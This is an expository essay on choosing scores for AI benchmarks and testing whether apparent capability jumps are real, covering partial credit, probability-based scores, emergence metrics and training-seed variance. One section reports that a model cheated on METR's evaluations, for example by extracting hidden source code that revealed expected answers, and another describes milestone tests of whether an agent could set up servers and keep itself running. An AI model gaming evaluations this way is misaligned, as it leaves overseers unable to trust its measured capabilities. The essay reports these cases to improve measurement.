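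A rubric based on one worked solution can give too few marks to other correct methods. Suppose a builder gives marks for writing down each carry in 482917 + 356248. A model that adds the thousands to get 838000, adds the rest to get 1165 and then combines them reaches the correct answer, 839165, but earns almost none of those marks. This may affect strong models most, since they are more likely to find a method the builder hadn't thought of, and the scores could then hide a real jump in capability or even show a decline. For this reason, Qin and colleagues did not show reference solutions to the model that wrote the checklists. A builder can also give full marks to any correct final answer and use the rubric only for wrong ones.

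Giving equal points to steps of unequal difficulty can move a jump in scores or hide it. Suppose a model must complete ten steps in order, and only one is hard. If the hard step is the fifth, every model that fails it scores 40%, and the first model to get past it scores 100%. If the hard step is the last, the same improvement raises the score from 90% to 100%. Grouping steps has a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the AISI range by nine milestones instead of 32 steps. Since 32 steps can't be divided equally among nine milestones, a model can appear to have made more progress by one count than by the other. Weighting steps by expert working time or by failure rates in a pilot may help, provided the builder sets the weights before the main run. Reporting the step at which each attempt stopped is even more informative.

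The judge can also distort partial-credit scores. Qin and colleagues tested theirs by taking items it had marked yes and replacing the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed its mark to no for 73.5% of the items and to no or abstain for 78.1%, so it still accepted about 22%. A judge that passed unmet items at that rate would give a score of about 22% to an attempt that met none of them. If stronger models also write more convincing logs, the judge will wrongly pass more of their unmet items, and the higher scores will look like progress. The same judge was fairly consistent over three passes, with an agreement of .905, but when Qin and colleagues used a different model as the judge, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only .615. The same judge should therefore score every model in a series, and a person should check a sample of its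 marks at both ends of the curve.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

Continuous scores can show progress before a model's printed answers change. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in performance. Models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than chance on the usual scores. But over the same range, their loss on the correct answers kept falling, which means they were improving.

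These scores require the probability the model gives to a particular piece of text, but many closed models return only the text they write. Models that reason at length before answering are also harder to score, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning. A builder can estimate a closed model's success rate by sampling many answers, but this doesn't measure how close the failed answers were to being correct.

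When token probabilities are available, how well they predict benchmark accuracy depends on the text used. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave 18 open models worked solutions to hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. At each token of a solution, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the next token, that token's rank and the model's uncertainty. They then tried to predict how the models would rank by accuracy on six benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text predicted the ranking poorly, with an average rank correlation of .36. The best single measure from the worked solutions reached .54 and a weighted combination .81, both on benchmarks not used to choose them. In a separate experiment, forecasts of accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute had about half the error of existing methods.

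The solutions came from other language models, but a closed model or a human expert could also supply them, because the method needs only the text of the solutions. The evaluator still needs access to the probabilities of the model under test. The combination also requires known accuracy scores from other benchmarks, which a builder may not have for a new kind of task. Because the model is given the expert's earlier steps before predicting the next one, it gets credit for continuing a good solution that it might never have started.

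### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

In their 2023 critique, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that edit distance can turn an abrupt curve into a smooth one. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had applied every score that BIG-Bench offers to three of its tasks with free-form answers, and the jump appeared under all of them. The scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar the two are. Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation".

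This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores based on whole words can be nearly as strict as exact match. If the answer is 378 and the model writes 376, no words match, so the answer earns no credit under BLEU or ROUGE. Wei and colleagues recognised this problem in two other tasks, including word unscrambling, and left them out because word-level credit makes no sense there. Partial credit can smooth a curve only if its units are no larger than the errors. For addition that means digits, and for a program it might mean individual tests.

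Wei and colleagues' analysis of the loss is harder to dismiss, since loss does not depend on words or pass marks. On the three free-form tasks they analyzed, the loss fell steadily while the task score stayed flat, and the loss curve then bent at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply. So the small models had been improving, but something also changed at the jump. Wei and colleagues could not use the early part of the loss curve to predict where it would bend.

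They found a different pattern on the three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the loss fell for both the correct and the incorrect options. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at that same scale. A builder who tracked only the loss on the correct option would have seen steady progress but couldn't have told when accuracy would rise.

### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

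*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to those incorrect options. A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, and most continuations are not among the options. To score a multiple-choice question, the software divides each option's probability by the total for all the options, so that their shares add up to 1, and takes the option with the largest share as the model's choice. The table shows how this can affect the score of a model that has improved.

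| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | .02 | .04 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | .01, .01, .01 | .05, .005, .005 |
| Correct option's share of the four | .40 | .40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .48 | .62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability, but that option's share of the total probability on the listed options is unchanged, the Brier score is worse and the answer is wrong. A model always picks the correct option when that option's share is above .50 and, with four options, never picks it when the share is below .25. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

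To measure the effect, Schaeffer and colleagues ran five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above .75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share fell to about 40%. It was similar with the Brier score and lower still with accuracy. The scoring methods ranked in the same order on the other benchmarks.

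Averaging over many questions does not solve this problem. A wrong option that gains probability changes the answer only if its probability was already close to the correct option's, so gains and losses on different questions need not cancel out. A forecast would have to track the probability of each wrong option on each question. That may be possible, because the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

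The models in this experiment had at most 13 billion parameters, and a high correlation with compute shows only that a score changes steadily, not that it can be extrapolated accurately. Still, the result shows that a smooth curve for the models already tested can be a poor guide to the next one, which is easy to miss when reading the 2023 critique, where the Brier score removed LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps. A benchmark builder with access to the probabilities should save those of the correct option and every wrong option before the division.

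### Between all and nothing

Some scoring rules give credit for partial answers but reserve a large share of the marks for complete ones. Vietnam's school-leaving examination has used such a rule since 2025. Each question in one part of the exam has four true/false statements, and getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, built a benchmark called THPT-Ladder from 632 items in these examinations and scored eight models by the official rules.

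The next table compares this ladder with binary and proportional scoring for a model that judges each statement correctly with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of judging a statement correctly | Binary | Ladder | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 (guessing) | .06 | .31 | .50 |
| .70 | .24 | .52 | .70 |
| .90 | .66 | .81 | .90 |

Under proportional credit, the two improvements of 20 points are worth the same. Under the binary rule, the second is worth more than twice the first, because all four statements must be right to earn any credit. The ladder falls between them, with gains of 21 and 29 points. Because its second gain is still larger, it can exaggerate a late rise, but much less than binary scoring does. Guessing earns .31 on the ladder, compared with .25 on an ordinary four-option question.

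Scores on the ladder also depend on how errors are spread across questions. On the 2026 biology paper, the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly, and so did a fixed string of answers chosen without regard to the questions. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions and earned 1.75 points. The fixed string got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35. Both would have earned 2.75 points under proportional credit, while under binary scoring the string would have earned 2 and the model none.

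Across the eight models, the ladder gave between .020 and .159 points less per question than proportional credit. The gap was largest for the weakest model, but accuracy on single statements did not determine its size. Claude Sonnet 5 judged slightly more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B, 93.5% against 92.6%, but scored slightly lower, .881 per question against .884. At Sonnet 5's accuracy, the mark could range from .869 to .932, depending on whether the errors were spread across many questions or concentrated in a few. These differences are small, but on the 2025 history examination, switching from proportional credit to the ladder lowered Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates.

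The fixed string did well because the official answers were unevenly distributed. Nguyen and colleagues found that "true, true, false, false" was the correct answer to 14.5% of questions, compared with the 6.25% expected from a balanced key. Giving that answer every time beat the expected score from random guessing on 18 of 20 papers. On this ladder, the fourth correct statement is worth as much as the first three together, so repeating one pattern scores well when that pattern is often the complete answer. A builder who uses a ladder should balance the key and measure the chance level with the best fixed answer as well as with random guessing.

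## Choosing the score and justifying the choice

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) advise benchmark builders to choose the task and the score separately. A builder can score six-digit addition in more than one way, for example, so they have to pick a scoring rule and say why it suits the purpose. Most benchmarks need a primary score to support the main claim and a diagnostic score to help explain the primary one. Builders can settle most cases by answering five questions in order.

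| Question | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the result for a decision about finished work, or for a forecast? | Decision: score what the user would accept. Forecast: include a score that can rise before the first full success. |
| 2. Does a half-finished item have value, or show danger? | Yes: partial credit can be the primary score. No: the primary score is binary. |
| 3. Are there intermediate results that every valid solution must pass through, and that somebody can check? | Yes: score them as milestones. No: score the parts of the finished output, or do without partial credit. |
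| 4. Would most models score zero under the binary rule? | Yes: add easier items, more attempts or a graded diagnostic score. No: the binary score may be enough. |
| 5. Are answer probabilities available? | Yes: save them and consider a continuous diagnostic score. No: work from the printed answers or saved files. |

If half-finished items are worthless, the primary score stays binary even when the benchmark is meant for forecasting, because people then want to forecast full success. The diagnostic score can supply the early signal.

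### Three cases with different answers

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. Someone who wants a theorem proved has no use for a proof with a gap, so the score should be binary. Two proofs of the same theorem may have no intermediate result in common, so the benchmark can't give partial credit for reaching set milestones. If most models score zero, the builder can add easier theorems or allow many more attempts, as in PassUntil. Allowing more attempts is reasonably safe here because the program very rarely accepts a faulty proof, though the rules must forbid changing the theorem or assuming it as an axiom.

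The probability a model gives to a known proof is a poor substitute for the model's success rate. Hu and colleagues note that a model may find a different solution, or write the same solution with different tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, has at least three ways to encode the string "123". The chance of success can therefore be much higher than the probability of any single correct answer.

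The choice of score is harder for a long office task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow the company's guide, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, recover employee details from an old report and react to an email that arrives while it is working. An employer can't pay a claim with the wrong amount, so full completion is the primary score. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports a partial score to tell failed attempts apart, based on checkpoints that average 27 per task.

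Most of these tasks can be done in several ways, so the checkpoints apply to the final state of the computer, in no fixed order. The hacking benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) can instead give credit for steps along the way, because each of its challenges has a single solution path. When a scorer checks only the final state, an agent can pass without doing what the user asked. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scorer checks only the places along it, a driving route will pass. The OSWorld 2.0 team searched for such loopholes and for correct results that the scorer would reject.

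The best set-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions allowed per step, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Among the models compared by task length, none completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, so only the partial score can separate them on those tasks. Completion matters more to a company deciding whether to hand over the work. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task, while the older Opus 4.7 cost about $34 and $185. Partial scores can't support this cost comparison unless someone assigns a dollar value to partly finished work.

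A benchmark meant to give early warning should instead use milestones as its primary score. For example, when a developer tests whether an agent could set up its own servers and keep itself running, complete successes are rare, and an agent that gets through three stages out of four is already a concern. Phuong and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 that starts the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, so that failure at an early stage doesn't hide ability at a later one.

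*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much reassurance a developer can take from an agent failing every time. If the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, its success rate per milestone could still be about 8.8%, because an agent with that rate would fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time (.912^40 ≈ .025). With an 8.8% success rate, it would pass all four milestones in a row about 6 times in 100,000. If every failure sends it back to the start, it can make up to 169 attempts at individual milestones before the risk of a complete success exceeds 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts, because it needs only four successes in total.

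The calculation requires every route to the goal to pass through the same milestones in the same order. It also assumes that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared states. The test can't check this assumption, which could fail if, for instance, the agent learns from its failures. Even if both conditions hold, ten failures per milestone are weak reassurance about an agent that can save its work and try again.

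### Smooth scores and the score people care about

The argument for using smooth scores is that people can extrapolate them. Patel and colleagues point out that small models and early checkpoints may all have about the same accuracy on hard tasks, so there is no trend to fit a curve to. Their scores based on token probabilities can still distinguish these models. In one experiment, they used very small models to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best billion-parameter model. Their predictions were as good as those from testing small models directly on the target tasks, and took about one ten-thousandth of the compute.

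Hu and colleagues object that a smooth stand-in doesn't explain a sudden rise in the target score. A stand-in is also difficult to use in practice. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that when the target is exact match or working code, it isn't obvious which probability should stand in for it or how to convert between the two. Patel and colleagues themselves cite a finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. They also cite a study by Lourie and others in which only a minority of the curves fitted to task performance extrapolated reliably, so extrapolating the target score directly isn't a safe alternative.

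The disagreement depends on how well anyone knows the link between the two scores. In the simple model of six-digit addition, the share of sums right is p^6, where p is the share of steps right, so a forecast that the next model will get 90% of steps right is also a forecast that it will get 53% of sums right. If the forecast for steps is off by 5 points either way, the result for sums could be anywhere from 38% to 74%. A small error in forecasting the smooth score therefore becomes a large error in forecasting the target, even when the link is known. If the link is unknown, as in LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, the smooth score can't be used to predict when models will start to succeed.

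Smooth scores are therefore the right choice for forecasting, provided someone has tested the link between the score and task success on models left out of the fit. Hu and colleagues are right to prefer binary scores when the question is whether a model can do the job now, or whether its success rate rose suddenly. Both sides agree that a binary score needs enough trials to measure weak models.

### One primary score and one diagnostic score

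The usual solution is to name one primary score in advance and compute a diagnostic score from the same outputs. If the two scores came from separate runs, a difference between them might only reflect a difference between the runs.

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports three scores for the same answers to 123 financial research questions, which experts had divided into 701 criteria. The atomic score is the share of all criteria met, the weighted score is the share of points earned when each question is worth 100, and the strict score is the share of questions with every criterion met. One question asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising. Its seven criteria are worth 10, 10, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 10 points. The table shows the three scores for four possible answers.

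| Answer | Atomic | Weighted | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies both source documents, but gives no figures | .29 | .20 | 0 |
| Finds every figure and adds up Meta's revenue, but gets the final division wrong | .71 | .80 | 0 |
| Gives the right percentage, but doesn't identify the industry report | .86 | .90 | 0 |
| Meets all seven criteria | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third answer is correct but fails the strict rule because the question also tests whether the model can support its answer. In the experiment, 201 of 1,150 correct answers lacked complete evidence. A builder who uses a binary score therefore has to specify what an answer must include to pass.

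The next table shows four of the 15 model configurations.

| Model | Atomic | Weighted | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 87.61% | 69.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 85.92% | 71.54% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 80.83% | 59.35% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.32% | 80.61% | 60.98% |

Someone who picks the scoring rule after seeing these results can declare either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol the winner. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead under strict scoring is three questions, from a single run of each model, so choosing the rule afterwards can present noise as a real difference. Kimi K3 is 5 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on one score and slightly behind on another. In a test for emergence, the same freedom lets a researcher choose whether to report a sudden jump or a steady climb, and the jump will usually attract more attention.

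A diagnostic score can also become less informative as models improve. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang et al., 2026) introduces a security task in which an agent has to find a generated value, carry out further steps and then reuse the value. Many of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came before it had seen the value, so they were not evidence that it couldn't reuse one. The paper therefore reports overall success, the share of runs in which the agent saw the value, and the success rate among those runs.

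They then tested whether a hint about the services on the network would help the agent find the value. Before the main study, they named the share of runs in which the agent saw the value as the primary outcome, because the hint was meant to change that share. It was 65.5% with an uninformative message and 95.4% with the hint. When they repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and seeing the value no longer reliably predicted success. A builder who tests a series of models should check for each one whether the diagnostic score still goes with success on the primary score.

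### Comparing figures from different rules

Scores calculated under different rules can't be compared, even on the same tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 18.5% completion and a partial score of 48.4% for its model on OSWorld 2.0. Comparing that partial score with Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% completion makes Qwen-CUA look more than twice as good, but it scores lower than Claude when both models are scored under the same rule, whichever rule is used.

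No formula converts between binary and partial-credit scores. Four of the set-ups in *OSWorld 2.0* had almost the same partial-credit score but different completion rates.

| Model and set-up | Partial score | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 49.1% | 13.9% |
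| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 48.9% | 18.2% |

A partial score of 49% can come from an agent that finishes some tasks and barely starts others, or from one that gets about halfway through every task. With 108 tasks, a five-point gap in completion is within sampling error, so the table doesn't prove that some set-ups are better at finishing. Still, the last column can't be calculated from the one before it.

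Scores computed with the same rule are not directly comparable if the tasks differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) also reports partial and binary scores on OSWorld 2.0, but it uses a later release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that run offline. It counts one task as zero because the set-up failed. A published score should come with the scoring rule, the set of tasks, the benchmark version and the treatment of failed runs.

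### Cheating and missing answers

The scoring rule must also specify how to count attempts in which the model cheats. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

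| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond them.

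Each way of handling attempts in which a model cheats has a bias. Counting them as failures can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives credit for finding a loophole. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It also raises a model's score if the model cheats mainly where it is stuck, because the discarded attempts would likely have been failures.

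The way the builder counts cheating can also create a jump. Suppose one model solves 38 of 100 items and never cheats. The next solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the builder discards those attempts and 70% if they count as successes, so the rise is 2, 19 or 32 points. For a claim about a named ability, the sensible default is to count cheating as failure and report the number of cheating attempts alongside the score. If the jump appears only when cheating is counted another way, the builder should call the result undecided. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason to keep both the same for the whole series.

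A benchmark also needs a rule for missing answers. In the FinFIRST experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid results for 117 of the 123 questions and Claude Opus 5 for 122, and Wang and colleagues marked the missing ones as failed. If only valid results counted, the weighted scores would be 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.3% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol would lead under both the weighted and the strict rule, so the apparent conflict between the rules may come from a few missing outputs. Leaving those questions out is not necessarily fairer, because a model that ran out of time on hard questions failed them. The builder should rerun the questions if the provider's service broke down.

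### A model justification

The statement below is for the addition test. A builder who adapts it should start with the reason given in its first sentence, because the other choices depend on that reason.

> The primary score is the share of six-digit sums with every digit right, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who asked for it. We expect the weaker models to score near zero, so we also report the share of correct digits in the same answers. This diagnostic score may help explain a jump but cannot establish or refute one. Answers obtained with a forbidden tool or a leaked answer key count as wrong, and we report how many there were. We rerun attempts lost to technical faults. We fixed these rules before testing any model in the series.

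## Testing whether an observed jump is real

Suppose accuracy on six-digit sums in the addition test stays near zero until one model reaches 60%. This rise can meet the plan's definition of a jump, which covers only the size of the rise and how it compares with earlier rises. The cause could still be the exact-match rule, the mix of items, the spacing of the models, a lucky training run or a change in the test set-up. The checks that need only the saved answers come first because they take the least effort.

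### Rescoring the same answers

The builder rescores the saved answers by the share of correct digits. The table shows two invented series of models. In each, the score on whole sums is p^6, where p is the digit score.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, digits right | 40% | 55% | 70% | 92% |
| Series A, whole sums right | 0.4% | 2.8% | 11.8% | 60.6% |
| Series B, digits right | 45% | 47% | 48% | 92% |
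| Series B, whole sums right | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 60.6% |

Both series meet the plan's size requirements. In series A, the exact-match score on whole sums rises by 49 points at the last step, more than five times the previous rise. The digit score rises more evenly, by 15, 15 and 22 points, so exact-match scoring explains most of the suddenness. In series B, the digit score hardly changes until it rises by 44 points between the same two models as the jump in whole sums, so exact-match scoring can't be the main explanation.

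Better formatting can also raise both scores at once, so the builder should check whether the format score rose in series B before drawing any conclusion from that series.

### The emergence score

Two people can look at the same plot and disagree about whether it shows a jump. The developers of BIG-Bench devised a formula to measure suddenness, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the emergence score:

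Emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next. The emergence score is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative otherwise. For scores of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 60%, the range is 59 and the steps are 0, 1, −1 and 59. The squared steps are 0, 1, 1 and 3,481, with a median of 1, so the emergence score is 59/√1, or 59. For scores of 10, 25, 40, 50 and 60%, the range is 50 and the median squared step is 162.5, so the emergence score is 50/√162.5, or about 3.9.

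BIG-Bench's companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. If scores never fall, linearity over n steps lies between √n, when the whole rise comes in one step, and n, when all the steps are equal. Five models give four steps, so linearity ranges from 2 to 4.

| Scores (%) | Emergence score | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 1, 60 | 59 | 2.0 |
| 10, 25, 40, 50, 60 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
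| 0, 0, 0, 0, 60 | Undefined | 2.0 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10, 60 | 6 | 2.3 |

In the third row the median step is zero, so the formula divides by zero. This happens easily on tests with few items. Suppose five models have true success rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 60%, which give an emergence score of 19. On a ten-item test, the four weaker models would all score zero about one time in five, and the jump would seem infinitely sudden. Noise can also lower the emergence score. The same five models could get the results in the last row, where random ups and downs make the typical step look large.

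The choice of models matters just as much. The formula uses model size only to order the models, so it ignores a wide gap in size between two of them. Adding weak models can also make a steady climb look like a jump. If five more models scoring 10% are added to the start of the series in the second row, more than half the steps are zero and the emergence score is undefined.

With only three models, the emergence score can be higher for steady improvement than for a sudden jump. Scores of 0, 0 and 60% give 1.4, while scores of 0, 30 and 60% give 2.0. The builder therefore needs at least four models, and enough items for the weak ones to get some right. Even then, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, a high value only suggests emergence, so it is a reason to look more closely.

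### Splitting the items by difficulty

An average score can hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions, as Wu and Lo found with 56 models. As model size increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. The average stayed flat up to a threshold, where scores on easy questions began to rise again.

Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It fits separate curves to scores on the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then extends both curves to predict when the average will rise sharply and how high it will go. If the method works, it can warn of a jump while the average is still flat. But the larger models already existed when they tested it, so the method has not yet been tested on a jump that nobody had seen.

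A more basic concern is that the questions were sorted by the small models' own scores, which can produce opposite trends by chance alone. Suppose a model guesses at 1,000 four-option questions and gets 250 right. If the builder labels those 250 "easy" and the rest "hard", the model scores 100% on the easy group and 0% on the hard one. A second model that also guesses will score about 25% on both. Scores seem to fall by 75 points on the easy group and rise by 25 on the hard group, while the average stays at about 25%.

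Sorting questions by the average score of several small models reduces the effect of luck but can produce curves like those Wu and Lo found. Suppose models of five sizes all guess, but models of similar size share biases, such as favouring option A. Their results on a question correlate at .5 for neighbouring sizes, and the correlation halves with each further step in size. The middle size correlates best with the average of all five because it has close neighbours on both sides. The next table shows how far above its usual score each size would score on the "easy" questions, in arbitrary units. It includes a sixth, larger model that was not used in the sorting.

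| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead on "easy" questions | 1.94 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

The lead rises and then falls, while the curve for the hard questions falls and then rises, even though no model has any relevant knowledge. Shared answering tendencies and sorting could therefore explain part of the pattern below the threshold, but not the later improvement in the average, because sorting doesn't change the total number of right answers.

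Wu and Lo have some evidence against this explanation. When they applied the same sorting to three tasks without a sudden rise, the opposite trends did not appear. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Small models may already be able to answer some questions on those tasks, so sorting would pick up real differences in difficulty. Below the threshold of an emergent task, the models are guessing, so sorting picks up more luck and shared tendencies.

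A better test would sort the questions using some models and plot the scores of others. Splitting one model family at random isn't enough, because its members may answer in similar ways. The builder should hold out whole families or set difficulty from human results. If the opposite trends persist in the held-out models, sorting is unlikely to be the cause. The addition test avoids the problem because the number of digits determines the tier.

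### Changing the scale

If a jump appears when the builder plots scores against parameter count but disappears when they plot them against training compute or loss, it probably comes from the spacing of the models or differences in their training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue for plotting scores against pre-training loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens.

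On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Models of different sizes had about the same scores at the same loss, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one stopped earlier.

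An ability that appears at a certain loss can seem to require a certain model size. For a fixed amount of training text, the usual formula for loss is L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the lowest loss the models can approach, and N₀ and α are constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More training text lowers the loss at every size, so the same ability appears in a smaller model.

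The formula also shows that the choice of axis changes a curve's shape. With L∞ = 1.7 and α = 0.3, cutting the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes 1.8 times as many parameters, while cutting it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 3.9 times as many. A skill that improves steadily by five points for every 0.1 drop in loss would therefore look more than twice as steep over the first range as over the second on a logarithmic parameter axis.

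Du and colleagues also tested whether the tipping point appeared because accuracy is an all-or-nothing score. On MMLU and C-Eval, they plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and both showed a tipping point at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

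A Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at identifying correct answers. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each on every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly, its average Brier score is 1.02. If it shifts to 40% for A and 20% for each of the others, the score improves to 0.78, although its probabilities still don't depend on the question. Before treating a smooth Brier curve as evidence of gradual learning, the builder should mark the score for uniform guessing on the plot.

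The tipping point is weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it may seem. Scores climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2, which would fail the addition plan's test for a jump. The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three training runs, because the 28 smaller models in a second experiment stayed near chance on all four tasks. Du and colleagues didn't report continuous scores for GSM8K, so exact-match scoring could still have contributed to the apparent jump on that task. Their comparison with Meta's LLaMA models covered question-answering and commonsense tasks, so it supports the link between loss and performance more than it supports the threshold.

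The figure of 2.2 also applies only to the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. To compare models from different families, they suggest measuring loss on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

### Repeating the training run

Plotting one training run at each model size assumes that the run is typical. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by training small networks from hundreds of random seeds. At each size, they trained 200 networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained another 250 networks at each size to count. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that failed on longer problems and one of runs that mostly succeeded.

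As the networks grew, the most common score for addition jumped from near zero to a high value, but the average over all runs rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers. On the counting task, different choices of seeds could produce either a steep jump or a nearly straight climb. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting values it produces for networks of different sizes aren't meaningfully related.

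Training only one model at each size can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model scores 80% if it acquires an ability and 2% if it doesn't, and the chance of acquiring it is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five successive sizes. The average score over many runs rises by about 16 points at each step. But with one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single jump of 78 points, and a 41% chance that the scores go up and down.

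Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in the addition networks when they measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, so exact match alone doesn't explain the clusters. In a grammar task, six-layer networks usually scored 100% but sometimes 0%, depending on which rule they had learned, while three-layer networks scored around 70%. An average of 70% can mean that every run is right 70% of the time, or that seven runs in ten are always right and the rest are always wrong.

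Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started from Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, and with more than 20%, all scored around chance or better. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough for every run to reach that level.

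The lower cluster consists of runs that never learned the answer format, so the split mainly reflects format rather than knowledge. The two clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < .001). The distribution of ordinary training loss across runs of the same kind had only one peak, which suggests that general training noise doesn't explain the split.

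This experiment is an imperfect stand-in for full training. All the runs started from the same trained weights except in the parts that had been reset, and the damage from resetting those parts may itself have helped to create two clusters. The reported number of runs is also inconsistent, at 80 for every mixture in the main text but 20 in an appendix for the mixtures used with the larger model. The results show that the seed can determine whether a small model learns a format, but not how often it determines whether a frontier model learns a subject like chemistry.

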